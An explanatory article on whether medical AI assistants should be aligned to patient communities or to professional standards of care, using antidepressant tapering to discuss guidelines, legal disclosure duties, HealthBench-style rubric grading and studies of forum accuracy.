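# Aligning medical assistants to patient community knowledge and to professional standards of care

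## Two sources of medical advice and how an assistant is aligned to them

A medical assistant is an AI system, usually a language model, that answers health questions from the public. Some companies build assistants for health, but many people ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Developers align an assistant by training and instructing it to give answers that some group of people considers good. In medicine, the two obvious groups are clinicians, including their professional bodies, and patients. Clinicians draw on training, trials and practice, while patients draw on their experience of the condition and its treatment, which many of them compare in online forums. When the two groups disagree, the developer has to choose whose answer the assistant gives or find some way to combine them.

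### A question with two answers

Suppose a person who has taken an antidepressant for years wants to stop and asks an assistant how fast to do it. The prescriber had already suggested a few weeks, while members of an online withdrawal group had suggested many months, cutting about a tenth of the dose at a time.

Disagreements like this happen. In *Social media group support for antidepressant deprescribing*, Coe surveyed 30 members of two Facebook groups for people coming off antidepressants. One British woman wrote that her psychiatrist told her to take half the dose for a week and then stop. She tried this twice, got terrible insomnia and went back on the drug. Her GP proposed skipping days, then cutting the dose by a third every three weeks. She wanted cuts of 10% and eventually tapered without telling the GP. The survey can't show how common such advice is, because its sample was small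 and made up of volunteers from support groups.

Official advice includes both short and long tapers. NHS Scotland's *Standard reduction approaches* allows four to six weeks for people with no history of distressing withdrawal, while its *Considerations for reduction and/or stopping an antidepressant* suggests that a taper over months may suit people treated for nine months or more. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* advises tapering over "several weeks or months" and takes a pragmatic approach because the best strategy is uncertain. According to *Stopping antidepressants*, a patient leaflet from the UK's Royal College of Psychiatrists, people who have taken the drug only briefly might halve the dose every two to four weeks. For people who have taken it for many months or years, the College thinks cuts of 5% or 10% are probably best from the start,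 and some need to get down to 2% of the original dose before they stop.

The two answers sound so different because they lead to tapers of very different lengths. Someone who halves the dose at each step gets below 2% of the starting dose in six steps, which takes three to six months at two to four weeks a step. Someone who cuts a tenth of the current dose each time needs about 38 steps, since 0.9^38 is roughly 0.018. The College's slow example plan also has 38 steps, which would take between a year and a half and three years at the same pace. Some specialist services work on a similar timescale. *Stabilise-reduce, stabilise-reduce*, a survey of services that help people come off prescribed drugs, lists a British one whose tapers usually last 12 to 24 months.

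So the forum's answer falls within the range of professional advice for at least some patients, but it is hard to know which ones. The College says the plan should take into account the drug, the dose, the length of treatment and any earlier withdrawal symptoms, and it concedes that nobody can yet predict who will get the more serious symptoms.

### Facts, experiences and judgements

Part of the trouble in a dispute like this is that people make three different kinds of statement and treat them as one.

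Some statements are about the body, and researchers can test them. For example, stopping an antidepressant suddenly makes withdrawal symptoms more likely, paroxetine and venlafaxine carry a higher risk than sertraline, and the College estimates that between a third and a half of people who take an antidepressant get withdrawal symptoms to some extent. The truth of these statements doesn't depend on whether a psychiatrist or a forum member makes them.

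In a report of experience, such as "I halved my dose and couldn't sleep," the person is the best witness to what happened but may not know why, and one report doesn't show how often it happens to others. Low mood and bad sleep after a dose cut could be withdrawal or could be the depression returning. The College suggests looking at the timing. Withdrawal usually begins within days of a cut and improves within days, or even hours, of restarting the drug, whereas depression typically takes weeks or months to return. This test is imperfect because fluoxetine leaves the body so slowly that withdrawal from it can start weeks after a cut.

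Patients also have to judge whether a slower taper is worth it. A two-year taper may mean two more years of weight gain or other side effects, and a lot of measuring liquids with a syringe. One person will gladly accept that to lower the risk of a bad withdrawal, while another will want to be done by summer. NHS Scotland points out that reducing the dose every four weeks may be more practical for people with work, family or caring commitments. Better trials can inform this choice but can't settle it, because it depends on what the patient values. Such choices between medically acceptable options are called preference-sensitive decisions.

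In practice, people mix the three. "Nobody should go faster than 10% a month" combines a claim about the body, probably some painful experience, and a view about how much delay is tolerable. One man in Coe's survey wrote that 99% of medical providers do not acknowledge antidepressant withdrawal, which turns his own experience into a statistic. Clinicians do this too: the same man recalled the usual reassurance that the drug was safe and that he could stop whenever he wanted, which states a personal estimate of risk as a fact.

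An assistant also has to do this with very little information. For *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues collected 11,000 real health conversations between people and chatbots. When people sought information, they most often asked about treatment or for lifestyle advice. The average message was 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and 55% of the conversations had only one turn. A person who asks how fast to stop an antidepressant may well not say which drug it is or how long they have taken it.

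### Communities, standards and signals

A patient community is a group of people with a shared condition who exchange information and support, usually in an online forum or group. A large example is Surviving Antidepressants, a peer support site for people tapering off antidepressants, which gets 750,000 hits a month according to National Elf Service's *Expertise from outside the Academy*. Experiential knowledge is what people learn by living with a condition or treatment, rather than from training or research.

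The professional standard of care is the care that competent clinicians would give in the circumstances, and courts use it to judge negligence. A clinical guideline is a professional body's published recommendations for a condition, normally graded by strength of evidence. A particular doctor's advice can differ from both. A week at half dose is far faster than anything the College now suggests for a long-term user, so an assistant that followed the College would have contradicted that woman's psychiatrist and given advice closer to that of her Facebook group. Guidelines also change. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, once advised tapering "normally over a four-week period" and now recommends that the patient's needs and choice set the pace, as The Pharmacist reported.

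Developers need data to align a model to a community or a standard. A patient signal is any data from patients that a developer uses to steer a model, such as posts, votes, ratings or survey answers. A clinical signal is any data from clinicians or guidelines used for the same purpose, such as ratings, source documents or rubrics (checklists for scoring an answer). Both terms describe where the data came from, not its quality. For example, a forum post that copies out the College's tapering plan is a patient signal, and a doctor's low rating of an answer for its chatty tone is a clinical signal.

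### Where the signals enter a model

Either signal can enter at four points. *Aligning Large Language Models with Healthcare Stakeholders* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews three of them, along with the written instructions that people give a finished model.

The earliest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. Text from the open web can easily include both withdrawal forums and professional leaflets, and the model learns from both without a reliable marker to tell them apart. Developers can change the mixture. Ding and colleagues cite PubMedBERT and GatorTron as models that researchers trained from scratch on biomedical text, and they want people to check data quality at this stage to keep bad content out.

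The next step is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, often a question paired with a good answer. A psychiatrist and an experienced forum member would write different answers to the tapering question, and the assistant will tend to imitate whichever it sees. The questions can come from patients even when the answers do not. Paruchuri and colleagues note that several widely used sets of medical questions come from patient forums or web searches.

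Developers can also ask raters to read two replies to the same question and pick the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to score replies, and the developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that score well. Patients who have been through withdrawal might prefer a reply that warns them about "brain zaps" and explains how to get small doses. Psychiatrists might prefer one that asks about suicidal thoughts and sends the person back to the prescriber. A developer who recruits raters from only one of these groups is therefore choosing which kind of medical advice the assistant will favor, perhaps without realizing it.

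The last point is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents for material relevant to a question and gives it to the model to use in its answer. The collection might hold guidelines, forum threads or both. A developer can replace an outdated guideline in an afternoon without changing the model, and can have the assistant name its source. Removing something a model learned in pretraining is much harder.

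Most assistants will have a mixture of influences. A model might pick up forum advice in pretraining, learn its manner from clinicians' examples, and then answer from a guideline. It would be hard to tell from the reply which of these had the most influence.

### How many people ask

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 34% said they ever use AI chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, and 22% said they use them to get information about treatments (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier, and that 31% use social media that often. Few people go to AI first, however. When YouGov asked Americans in July 2026 where they had first gone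 for health information in the previous three months, 8% named AI tools, 5% social media and 2% online forums, compared with 24% for search engines and 22% for healthcare professionals.

Forum use is harder to measure because pollsters tend to group forums with social media. The closest figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, which surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025. It found that 66% at least sometimes get health information from people with a similar health issue, who may be friends, relatives or strangers online, and 85% at least sometimes get it from healthcare providers.

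Studies disagree on how much trust varies by source. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online crowd workers and found that perceived quality and trust varied little across types of source. Pew Research Center found wide differences, and its survey deserves more weight because it was much larger and nationally representative. Among people who use each source, 65% rate information from healthcare providers as highly accurate, compared with 48% for major health websites, 18% for chatbots and 7% for social media. KFF's May 2026 poll also found differences by source, with 80% of adults confident that they could tell true from false in what a doctor tells them, compared with 61% for social media and 56% for AI chatbots.

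### The case for patient communities and the case against

People who want assistants to learn from patient communities argue that patients see harms and practical problems that medicine misses. Members of Coe's groups repeatedly described doctors who did not know how to help them stop or who mistook withdrawal for relapse, and credited other members with teaching them to taper. Professional bodies have accepted some of this. The Royal College of Psychiatrists asked NICE to revise its advice after listening to patients as well as GPs, according to the College's *RCPsych calls on NICE to update its antidepressant withdrawal advice* (2019). The College's then president said that the patient behind Surviving Antidepressants also contributed to the thinking that informed the College's own guidance.

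Many of the practical problems are mundane. Advice to cut a dose by 5%, for example, is not much use to someone whose tablets aren't made in small enough doses. In *I Wish It Were More Often Told to People*, an analysis of free-text survey answers about coming off psychiatric drugs, both patients and health professionals asked for lower-dose forms. Members of a withdrawal group have usually had to solve this problem already.

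The opposing argument is that forums mislead, and that an assistant spreads their errors to more people. People who stopped a drug easily have little reason to join a withdrawal group, so its members can describe their own experiences honestly and still give a newcomer an exaggerated idea of the risk. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when people who post differ from those who don't. A frightened reader might spend two years on a taper that could have taken two months, or stay on a drug that no longer helps. On other subjects the errors are cruder. KFF found that people who use social media or AI chatbots for health information at least weekly are more likely than others to endorse false claims about vaccines. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust vaccines may seek out such sources.

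The two Facebook groups in Coe's survey had about 4,000 and 5,000 members. Readers of a thread there can see who is giving the advice and whether anyone objected. An assistant can give the same advice to anyone who asks, in one confident paragraph with no author and no replies. Many people will not check it. Of the 63 chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey, 12 cross-checked what they read and 30 followed the advice, although people followed advice from other online sources even more often.

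Wide reach spreads mistakes as well as good advice, however. An assistant that repeated NICE's earlier advice would have steered many long-term users towards a four-week taper, including people who needed far longer. Defenders of patient communities can fairly say that forum members were among those who objected. Critics can answer that a guideline at least has named authors and a process for revising it, while nobody is responsible for correcting a forum. Which point should count for more depends on how often each source is wrong and how long its mistakes last.

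## How professional standards are made, how firm they are, and how they enter assistants

Outsiders can check how a professional body reached a guideline's advice and how much evidence it had. Many recommendations rest on less evidence than their wording suggests. That weakness passes into medical assistants because developers draw much of the clinical signal from guidelines and from the opinions of physicians who have read them.

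### How a panel writes a guideline

The body that wants a guideline appoints a panel, mostly clinicians and researchers, often with one or two patients. The panel first turns a clinical problem into a question that studies could answer by naming a group of patients, a treatment, an alternative and the outcomes that matter. For the antidepressant question, the panel might compare a twelve-month taper with a four-week one in adults who have taken the drug for over a year. The choice of outcomes affects the later work, because a panel that counts only relapses into depression will look for different studies from one that also counts insomnia and days off work.

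Reviewers then search for all the relevant studies, combine the results where they can, and decide how far to trust them. For that last step, many guideline bodies use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, contradict each other, cover different patients or treatments from the ones in question, or are too small to give a precise answer. They also lower it if they suspect that researchers left disappointing results unpublished. They can raise it if an effect is very large, grows with the dose, or appears despite biases that should have hidden it.

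Suppose the reviewers found one randomised trial of tapering, with 60 participants and 12 weeks of follow-up. Its evidence would start at high certainty, drop one level because the trial is small, and probably drop another because 12 weeks is too short to test a slow taper. The resulting low certainty means the true effect could differ substantially from the trial's result. A thousand forum posts about bad withdrawals would probably be rated very low certainty, because nobody can tell how many people tapered the same way without trouble.

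Under GRADE's evidence-to-decision framework, the panel moves from evidence to a recommendation by weighing benefits against harms and considering how certain the evidence is, how much patients care about each outcome, what the treatment costs, and whether people would accept it and could manage it. Panels usually try to agree and vote if they can't. A strong recommendation means the panel believes nearly all informed patients would want the treatment. A conditional one means it believes most would but many would not, so the clinician should help each patient decide. Low-certainty evidence usually leads to a conditional recommendation. An assistant that repeats a conditional recommendation as an instruction leaves out the patient's part in the decision.

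A panel can learn what patients value from surveys and interview studies, or by asking its own patient members. NICE committees, for example, have at least two lay members. These members can get withdrawal symptoms added to the list of outcomes, challenge an assumption that everyone wants the fastest taper, and perhaps persuade the panel to make a strong recommendation conditional. But they can't make up for missing trials, and on a panel of fifteen the other members can outvote them. Nor can two people represent everyone who takes the drug. Someone who had a terrible withdrawal could want quite different advice from someone who barely noticed it, and the panel may have recruited only one of them.

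### How much evidence there is

Some bodies use their own scales instead of GRADE. The main European and American cardiology societies give each recommendation a class for how strongly they recommend it and a level for the evidence behind it. Level A evidence comes from several randomised trials or one large one, level B from a single trial or observational studies, and level C from expert opinion.

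Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, counted these labels in 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Of nearly 11,000 recommendations, 14.1% had level A evidence and 46% rested on expert opinion alone, yet 48.9% were in the strongest class. At least 71% of the strongest recommendations therefore lacked level A evidence, even if every recommendation that had it was in that class. The proportions changed little over the twelve years.

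Gomes and colleagues also used a standard checklist to score how rigorously the societies had worked, and the average was 29 points out of 56. Only 2 of the 47 European guidelines reported a systematic search for evidence, compared with 27 of the 29 American ones. The lowest-scoring item was the procedure for updating the guideline, at 1.6 out of 7, which suggests that mistakes might go uncorrected for a long time. The scores don't show how much say patients had, because the researchers used only the checklist's section on rigour, and a separate section covers whether the societies sought patients' views.

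Expert opinion can be right, and some advice has no trial behind it because a trial would be unethical or nobody would think one worth running. But cardiology has many large trials, so most other specialties probably don't have much stronger evidence for their guidelines. The professional societies are fairly modest about their guidance. The 2016 AHA/ACC guideline on artery disease in the legs describes guidelines as meeting patients' needs "in most, but not all, circumstances" and warns against letting them replace clinical judgement. Assistants seldom mention such caveats unless trained or instructed to.

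### When official bodies disagree

Two respectable bodies can also publish opposite advice. The United States has recommended chickenpox vaccination for all children since the mid-1990s, while the United Kingdom added it to the routine childhood schedule only in January 2026. British advisers had worried that if fewer children caught chickenpox, adults would get fewer natural boosts to their immunity and more of them would develop shingles. In 2025, a parent in Boston who asked whether a healthy toddler needed the vaccine should have been told yes, while a parent in Birmingham should have been told that it wasn't routine.

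Professional and government recommendations sometimes differ within a single country. In 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics kept recommending Covid-19 vaccination for children under two after the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had stopped recommending it for all healthy children. The gap widened in January 2026, when the CDC cut its childhood recommendations to 11 diseases while the Academy still recommended vaccines against 18, according to CBS News' *American Academy of Pediatrics releases childhood vaccine recommendations that differ from CDC*. The Academy told parents in *What is the difference between the AAP recommended immunization schedule* that the federal cut was not based on new scientific evidence.

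The federal position also kept changing. In March, Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reported that a court had temporarily blocked the schedule changes. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reported that in August President Trump signed an order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and asking parents and doctors to space out the ones given. In October, a government lawyer argued in an appeals court that a judge's block on the health secretary's appointees was stopping the federal vaccine panel from meeting at all, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*.

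What an assistant tells a parent in this situation probably depends on choices made without vaccines in mind. A model that finished training in 2025 will have trained mostly on the older schedule. One that searches the web and gives priority to government sites will repeat whatever the CDC's page shows that week. A good answer would name both bodies and explain where they differ.

Medical assistants don't always use current guidelines or disclose where sources disagree. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI pays too little attention to what happens to patients after treatment. In one of their examples, OpenEvidence, an assistant that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature, was asked to plan treatment for a real Mayo Clinic patient. It followed guidelines from 2018, left out newer ones, and didn't indicate that other sources interpret the patient's laboratory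 measurements differently. Critics chose this case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The problem could arise because a retrieval system fetches the passage that best matches the question, and a passage from one guideline rarely mentions that another body disagrees.

*A Comparison of Different Guidelines for the Treatment of Acute Heart Failure* looked at advice from five bodies and found that they grade evidence differently, which made direct comparison difficult even for specialists. A developer therefore also cannot simply tell the assistant to prefer the guideline with the higher grade.

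### What the law requires of doctors

English courts have had to decide when professional opinion settles a dispute and when the patient's view does. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a man with depression suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors reject it, and the jury found for the hospital. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

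*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) was about what a doctor must tell the patient. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and her obstetrician did not mention a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth, thinking that most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. This happened, and the boy was left severely disabled. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would.

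The same court later said, in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), that professional opinion determines which alternatives count as reasonable. For a long-term antidepressant user, *Bolam* therefore governs whether a prescriber was negligent to suggest a four-week taper. But the Royal College of Psychiatrists treats slower tapers as reasonable, so a prescriber who mentions only the four-week plan and says nothing about withdrawal could be liable under *Montgomery*. A developer could divide decisions in a similar way, with clinicians deciding which options the assistant may offer and patients having a say in which risks and alternatives it must mention.

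Roughly half of American states judge disclosure by what a reasonable doctor would have told the patient, and most of the rest judge it by what a reasonable patient would have wanted to know. A doctor who didn't mention withdrawal could therefore be negligent in one state but not in another.

Kaul and Khurshid explain that following a guideline may help clear a doctor of malpractice in court, but departing from one does not by itself show malpractice. They worry that an assistant that relies on guidelines will learn to give answers that are "merely defensible rather than accurate."

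### How physicians score an assistant's answers

Kaul and Khurshid compared the data used to train recent medical models. Language models were trained on publications, guidelines, exam questions and sometimes patient records. Only small models that process coded medical events instead of language were trained on treatments paired with patient outcomes. So a medical assistant's training on treatments comes mostly from what clinicians have written about them. Developers then refine the assistant using clinicians' judgements of its answers. The best-known collection of these judgements is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025.

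HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries helped build it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Its users include members of the public and health professionals. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should avoid. A language model, GPT-4.1, judges which criteria the reply meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available, and scores below zero count as zero.

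Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, test DR. INFO, a clinical assistant made by their own company, Synduct. In one example, a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that won't stop, and that the patient's blood pressure is falling despite treatment with clotting factor. DR. INFO recommends fluids and more clotting factor but never says to call for help.

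| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12, which becomes 0. If the same reply had opened with "Call the rapid response team now," it would have gained the first 10 points and avoided the penalty, for a score of 17/25 = 0.68. The difference is this large because the physicians counted the omission twice, once as missed points and once as a penalty.

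Giving heavy weight to advice to seek care seems right when a patient may be bleeding to death. It would be less helpful to weight "speak to your prescriber" as heavily in a rubric on antidepressant tapering, because the person asking may already have spoken to the prescriber and doubted the answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, includes one analysis without the criteria about seeking care, to see how much they affect the results.

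A developer can use a rubric to train a model as well as test it, by using the grader's scores in place of a reward model's. Even developers who use rubrics only for testing will tend to keep the model versions that score best. OpenAI has a global network of physicians who review outputs, identify failures and write evaluation criteria, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*.

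### How far the physicians agreed

To check the grading, OpenAI asked physicians to judge whether replies met 34 widely shared criteria, such as whether a reply sent someone to emergency care when it should have. OpenAI reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and the physicians split on 22.5% of them. Most cases had only two judges.

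Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. When a conversation left out information that a doctor would want, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as in conversations with no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was unsettled, the odds were no higher than normal. Missing information is a problem for an assistant that serves the public, because people tend to write short messages. Two psychiatrists may well disagree about a reply to "how fast can I come off my antidepressant?" because each imagines a different drug and a different patient.

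GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that it scores 0.709 on macro F1, an agreement measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". On the same measure, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for physicians and 0.698 for another automated grader, Gemma-4-31B. This level of agreement is high enough for an automated grader to replace a physician, provided that agreement is what matters.

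Kaul and Khurshid object that agreement with physicians doesn't show that a model's judgments are correct. In the 5,105 cases they examined, two physicians and GPT-4.1 judged whether a reply was free of factual errors, and the physicians disagreed with each other in about a quarter. Even if all three were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4.1 could have been right in anywhere from 66% to 100% of cases with the same agreement figures. Nobody had checked the replies against anything except physicians' opinions. The objection is strongest for factual criteria, because for questions like whether a reply is kind or clear, people's opinions are the only thing to measure.

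### Current scores and newer benchmarks

By late 2026 HealthBench had become less useful for comparing the best models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scores 58.3 out of 100 on the full benchmark, compared with 57.0 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a subset of 1,000 hard conversations, Astra scores 36.6 and Sol 33.1, and both score 95.5 on the subset that uses the widely shared criteria. OpenAI thinks the benchmark is approaching a noise ceiling, the point beyond which differences between scores mostly reflect inconsistent grading. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks, tried HealthBench on eight models and dropped it because their scores were not different enough to separate the models well.

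OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations in which clinicians ask the questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at launch, a version of ChatGPT for clinicians scored 59.0, while answers written by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Astra scored 64.7 in September 2026, down from 68.2 before a deduction for length. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 because long answers have more chances to meet a criterion.

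One reason physicians did so badly on a test that physicians wrote could be that they write rubrics differently from how they practise. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts and decisions in HealthBench Professional to a passage in a guideline or a similar document. Large studies of real care have found that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of that gap comes from ignorance or out-of-date training, and some may reflect good judgement about individual patients. Either way, a model that learns from these rubrics learns something closer to the guidelines than to what doctors do, including the guidelines' weaknesses.

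*InclusionMed* gives a rough idea of how today's models would handle the tapering question. Across the ten highest-ranked models, psychiatry had the lowest median of the six named specialties on HealthBench Professional, at 49.4, and individual models ranged from 23.0 to 70.2. Treatment planning had the lowest median of five kinds of clinical work, and patient communication had the highest median of six kinds of expertise, at 69.1. A model might therefore explain a poor tapering plan clearly. These scores are for answers to clinicians, and questions from the public could produce a different pattern.

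Several groups have tried to tie rubrics more closely to evidence. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to the strength of the evidence for them, and generates rubrics automatically from guidelines using GRADE. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), fourteen clinicians at Chinese hospitals linked each medical criterion to a source and matched its wording to the certainty of the evidence, so that "should be considered" and "diagnostic of" count as different answers. *EvidenceAgentBench* also uses GRADE certainty in its scoring, but its author drafted the rubrics and physicians have not yet validated them.

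This approach should suit the tapering question better than a plain list of facts. A reply would lose points for overconfidence if it presented four weeks as enough for everyone, or 10% a month as the only safe rate. However, a criterion copied from a poor guideline will also be poor, even if it includes a reference.

Scores from different studies may not be comparable, because graders and scoring rules differ. *MeditronFO* used its own grader on a model that OpenAI had already tested, and the model scored 6.4 points lower on the widely shared criteria than it had in OpenAI's test. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to a reply that meets too few of them, so a middling answer that would earn partial credit on HealthBench can score zero.

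### Answering from guidelines

Several assistants use retrieval to answer from guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid describe a treatment-planning component in Google's research system AMIE that searches only clinical guidelines and cites them. OpenEvidence and ChatGPT for Healthcare cite guidelines among other authoritative documents. Retrieval makes sources easier to check and update, and it may also improve the answers. DR. INFO, which uses retrieval, scored 0.68 on the hard HealthBench conversations, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5, although Ravichandran and colleagues were testing their own company's product.

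Problems arise with patients the guideline wasn't written for. Kaul and Khurshid gave OpenEvidence a case from a published report about an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who had swollen feet and often failed to take her pills. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. She was taking furosemide to treat it, and the furosemide was making her low potassium worse. Her physician recognized this sequence, replaced the diltiazem, cut the furosemide, and switched another drug to a once-daily version so that she had fewer pills to manage. OpenEvidence proposed raising the furosemide and adding two more drugs, a plan it described as guideline-directed. ChatGPT for Clinicians and ChatGPT for Healthcare did slightly better because they identified that she wasn't taking her pills, but neither suggested less furosemide.

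A heart failure guideline covers which drugs help in much more detail than how to respond to a woman who is tired of taking pills. Patients on a heart forum might well have asked her about that first. This is again a single case, and better retrieval might have found advice on side effects or on cutting back medicines in old age. But the assistant would have had to identify a side effect as a possibility before searching for one.

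The choice of document can override reasoning that a model is capable of. In another test, Kaul and Khurshid gave Gemini the official label for ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and described a patient whose pancreatitis the drug had cured. Gemini relied on the label and answered that the drug would be ineffective. When they added the published case report, it changed its answer. It also correctly rejected the drug for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol, so it wasn't simply endorsing the drug for any pancreatitis. Drug labels set out what a manufacturer may claim and omit unapproved uses that are ordinary practice in some specialties.

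### Whether patients helped to write the criteria

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria. Patients appear in it as the people asking many of the questions, and some criteria reward plain language or explanations suited to a layperson. These criteria reflect what physicians believe patients need, and the physicians may often be right. The newer benchmarks focus less on the public. None of the five that *InclusionMed* uses to rank models is mainly about helping patients, and the paper acknowledges that better scores on them don't show that models have become more useful to patients.

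Smaller studies follow a similar pattern. *Large language models versus healthcare professionals in providing medical information* (Jacobs, Oosterhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that compared chatbots' answers with clinicians' answers or with guidelines. Only three used questions that patients had sent through an online health service. The rest took questions from lists of frequently asked questions or had physicians make them up. The raters included 93 health professionals and 31 patients, but every study judged the answers against a professional standard.

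Patients can take part in this work. In *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation*, Hua and Xia drew on input from patients, clinicians, developers and policymakers to organise 271 questions for assessing health chatbots. Their framework is a checklist for judging a whole product on matters such as privacy, fairness and ease of use. A grader could not use it to decide whether a particular reply about tapering is good.

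A HealthBench-style rubric could include patients' criteria without changing the method. Suppose psychiatrists write three criteria for the tapering question: the reply warns against stopping suddenly (+8), asks which drug it is and how long the person has taken it (+7), and suggests talking to the prescriber (+5). A reply that does all three scores 20/20, whether or not it explains how to take a dose smaller than the smallest tablet. If someone from a withdrawal group adds that explanation as a fourth criterion, worth 5 points, a reply that meets only the first three scores 20/25, or 0.8.

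## How accurate patient forums are

A developer who asks members of a withdrawal group to write rubric criteria, or trains a model on their posts, needs to know how often those members are right. Published figures for misinformation in patient forums range from about one in 450 messages to nearly 60% of threads. Some forums are less accurate than others, but much of the range comes from differences in what researchers counted and whom they asked to judge it.

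### Studies that found few errors

The lowest figure, 0.22% of messages with a false or misleading statement, comes from a breast cancer mailing list with about 500 members and no moderator. Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam (2006), in *Accuracy and self correction of information*, read all 4,600 messages that members posted between January and late April 2005. A general practitioner picked out 32 statements that looked false or misleading. An internist and a breast surgeon checked them against the medical literature, and the three agreed that 10 were false or misleading. Other members corrected seven of the ten, on average within about four and a half hours.

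The true figure was probably higher. Only one general practitioner did the first screening, so anything they missed was left out of the count. The researchers also excluded questions and anything phrased as an opinion, although a lot of bad advice is phrased that way.

Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, asked people to judge 25 whole threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox. The threads came from Reddit, the British parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. Seventeen people, eight of them doctors, returned 78 complete assessments. Assessors scored threads from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on each of five criteria, for a total between 5 and 25: accuracy, completeness, how sensible the replies were, whether a reader would act appropriately, and how useful the person asking would find them.

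Twenty-five of the assessments scored from 5 to 10 (the best band), 38 from 11 to 15, 12 from 16 to 20, and only 3 from 21 to 25 (the worst). Assessors found threads incomplete more often (18 assessments) than inaccurate (11). Chickenpox threads accounted for 17 of the 20 poorest assessments, partly because members argued about vaccines and herbal remedies. The sample was small, though, and the researchers picked the threads by hand, left out questions with fewer than two replies, and could not recruit anyone with HIV.

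*Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) compared parents' advice with reference works that clinicians use, such as UpToDate. Over six months in 2016, 74 replies on BabyCenter and 337 on WhattoExpect gave advice about a child's health. The reference works fully or partly supported 54.1% of this advice on BabyCenter and 47.2% on WhattoExpect, and contradicted 16.2% and 6.3%, respectively. For about a quarter of the advice on each site, Farrell found no evidence either way, often because it concerned natural remedies that nobody has studied properly. The supported share rises to 77% on BabyCenter and 88% on WhattoExpect if we count only the advice that the reference works supported or contradicted.

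Caldwell-Harris, McGlowan and Beitia (2023), in *Autistic discussion forums*, searched 300 posts from Reddit, Quora and the autism site Wrong Planet for 17 myths about autism, using a list from health websites. The myths included that vaccines cause autism and that autistic people lack empathy. Fifty-two posts touched on a myth, and none endorsed one. Twenty-one challenged the myth, 9 described other people who believed it, and 22 discussed how part of it might be true for some people.

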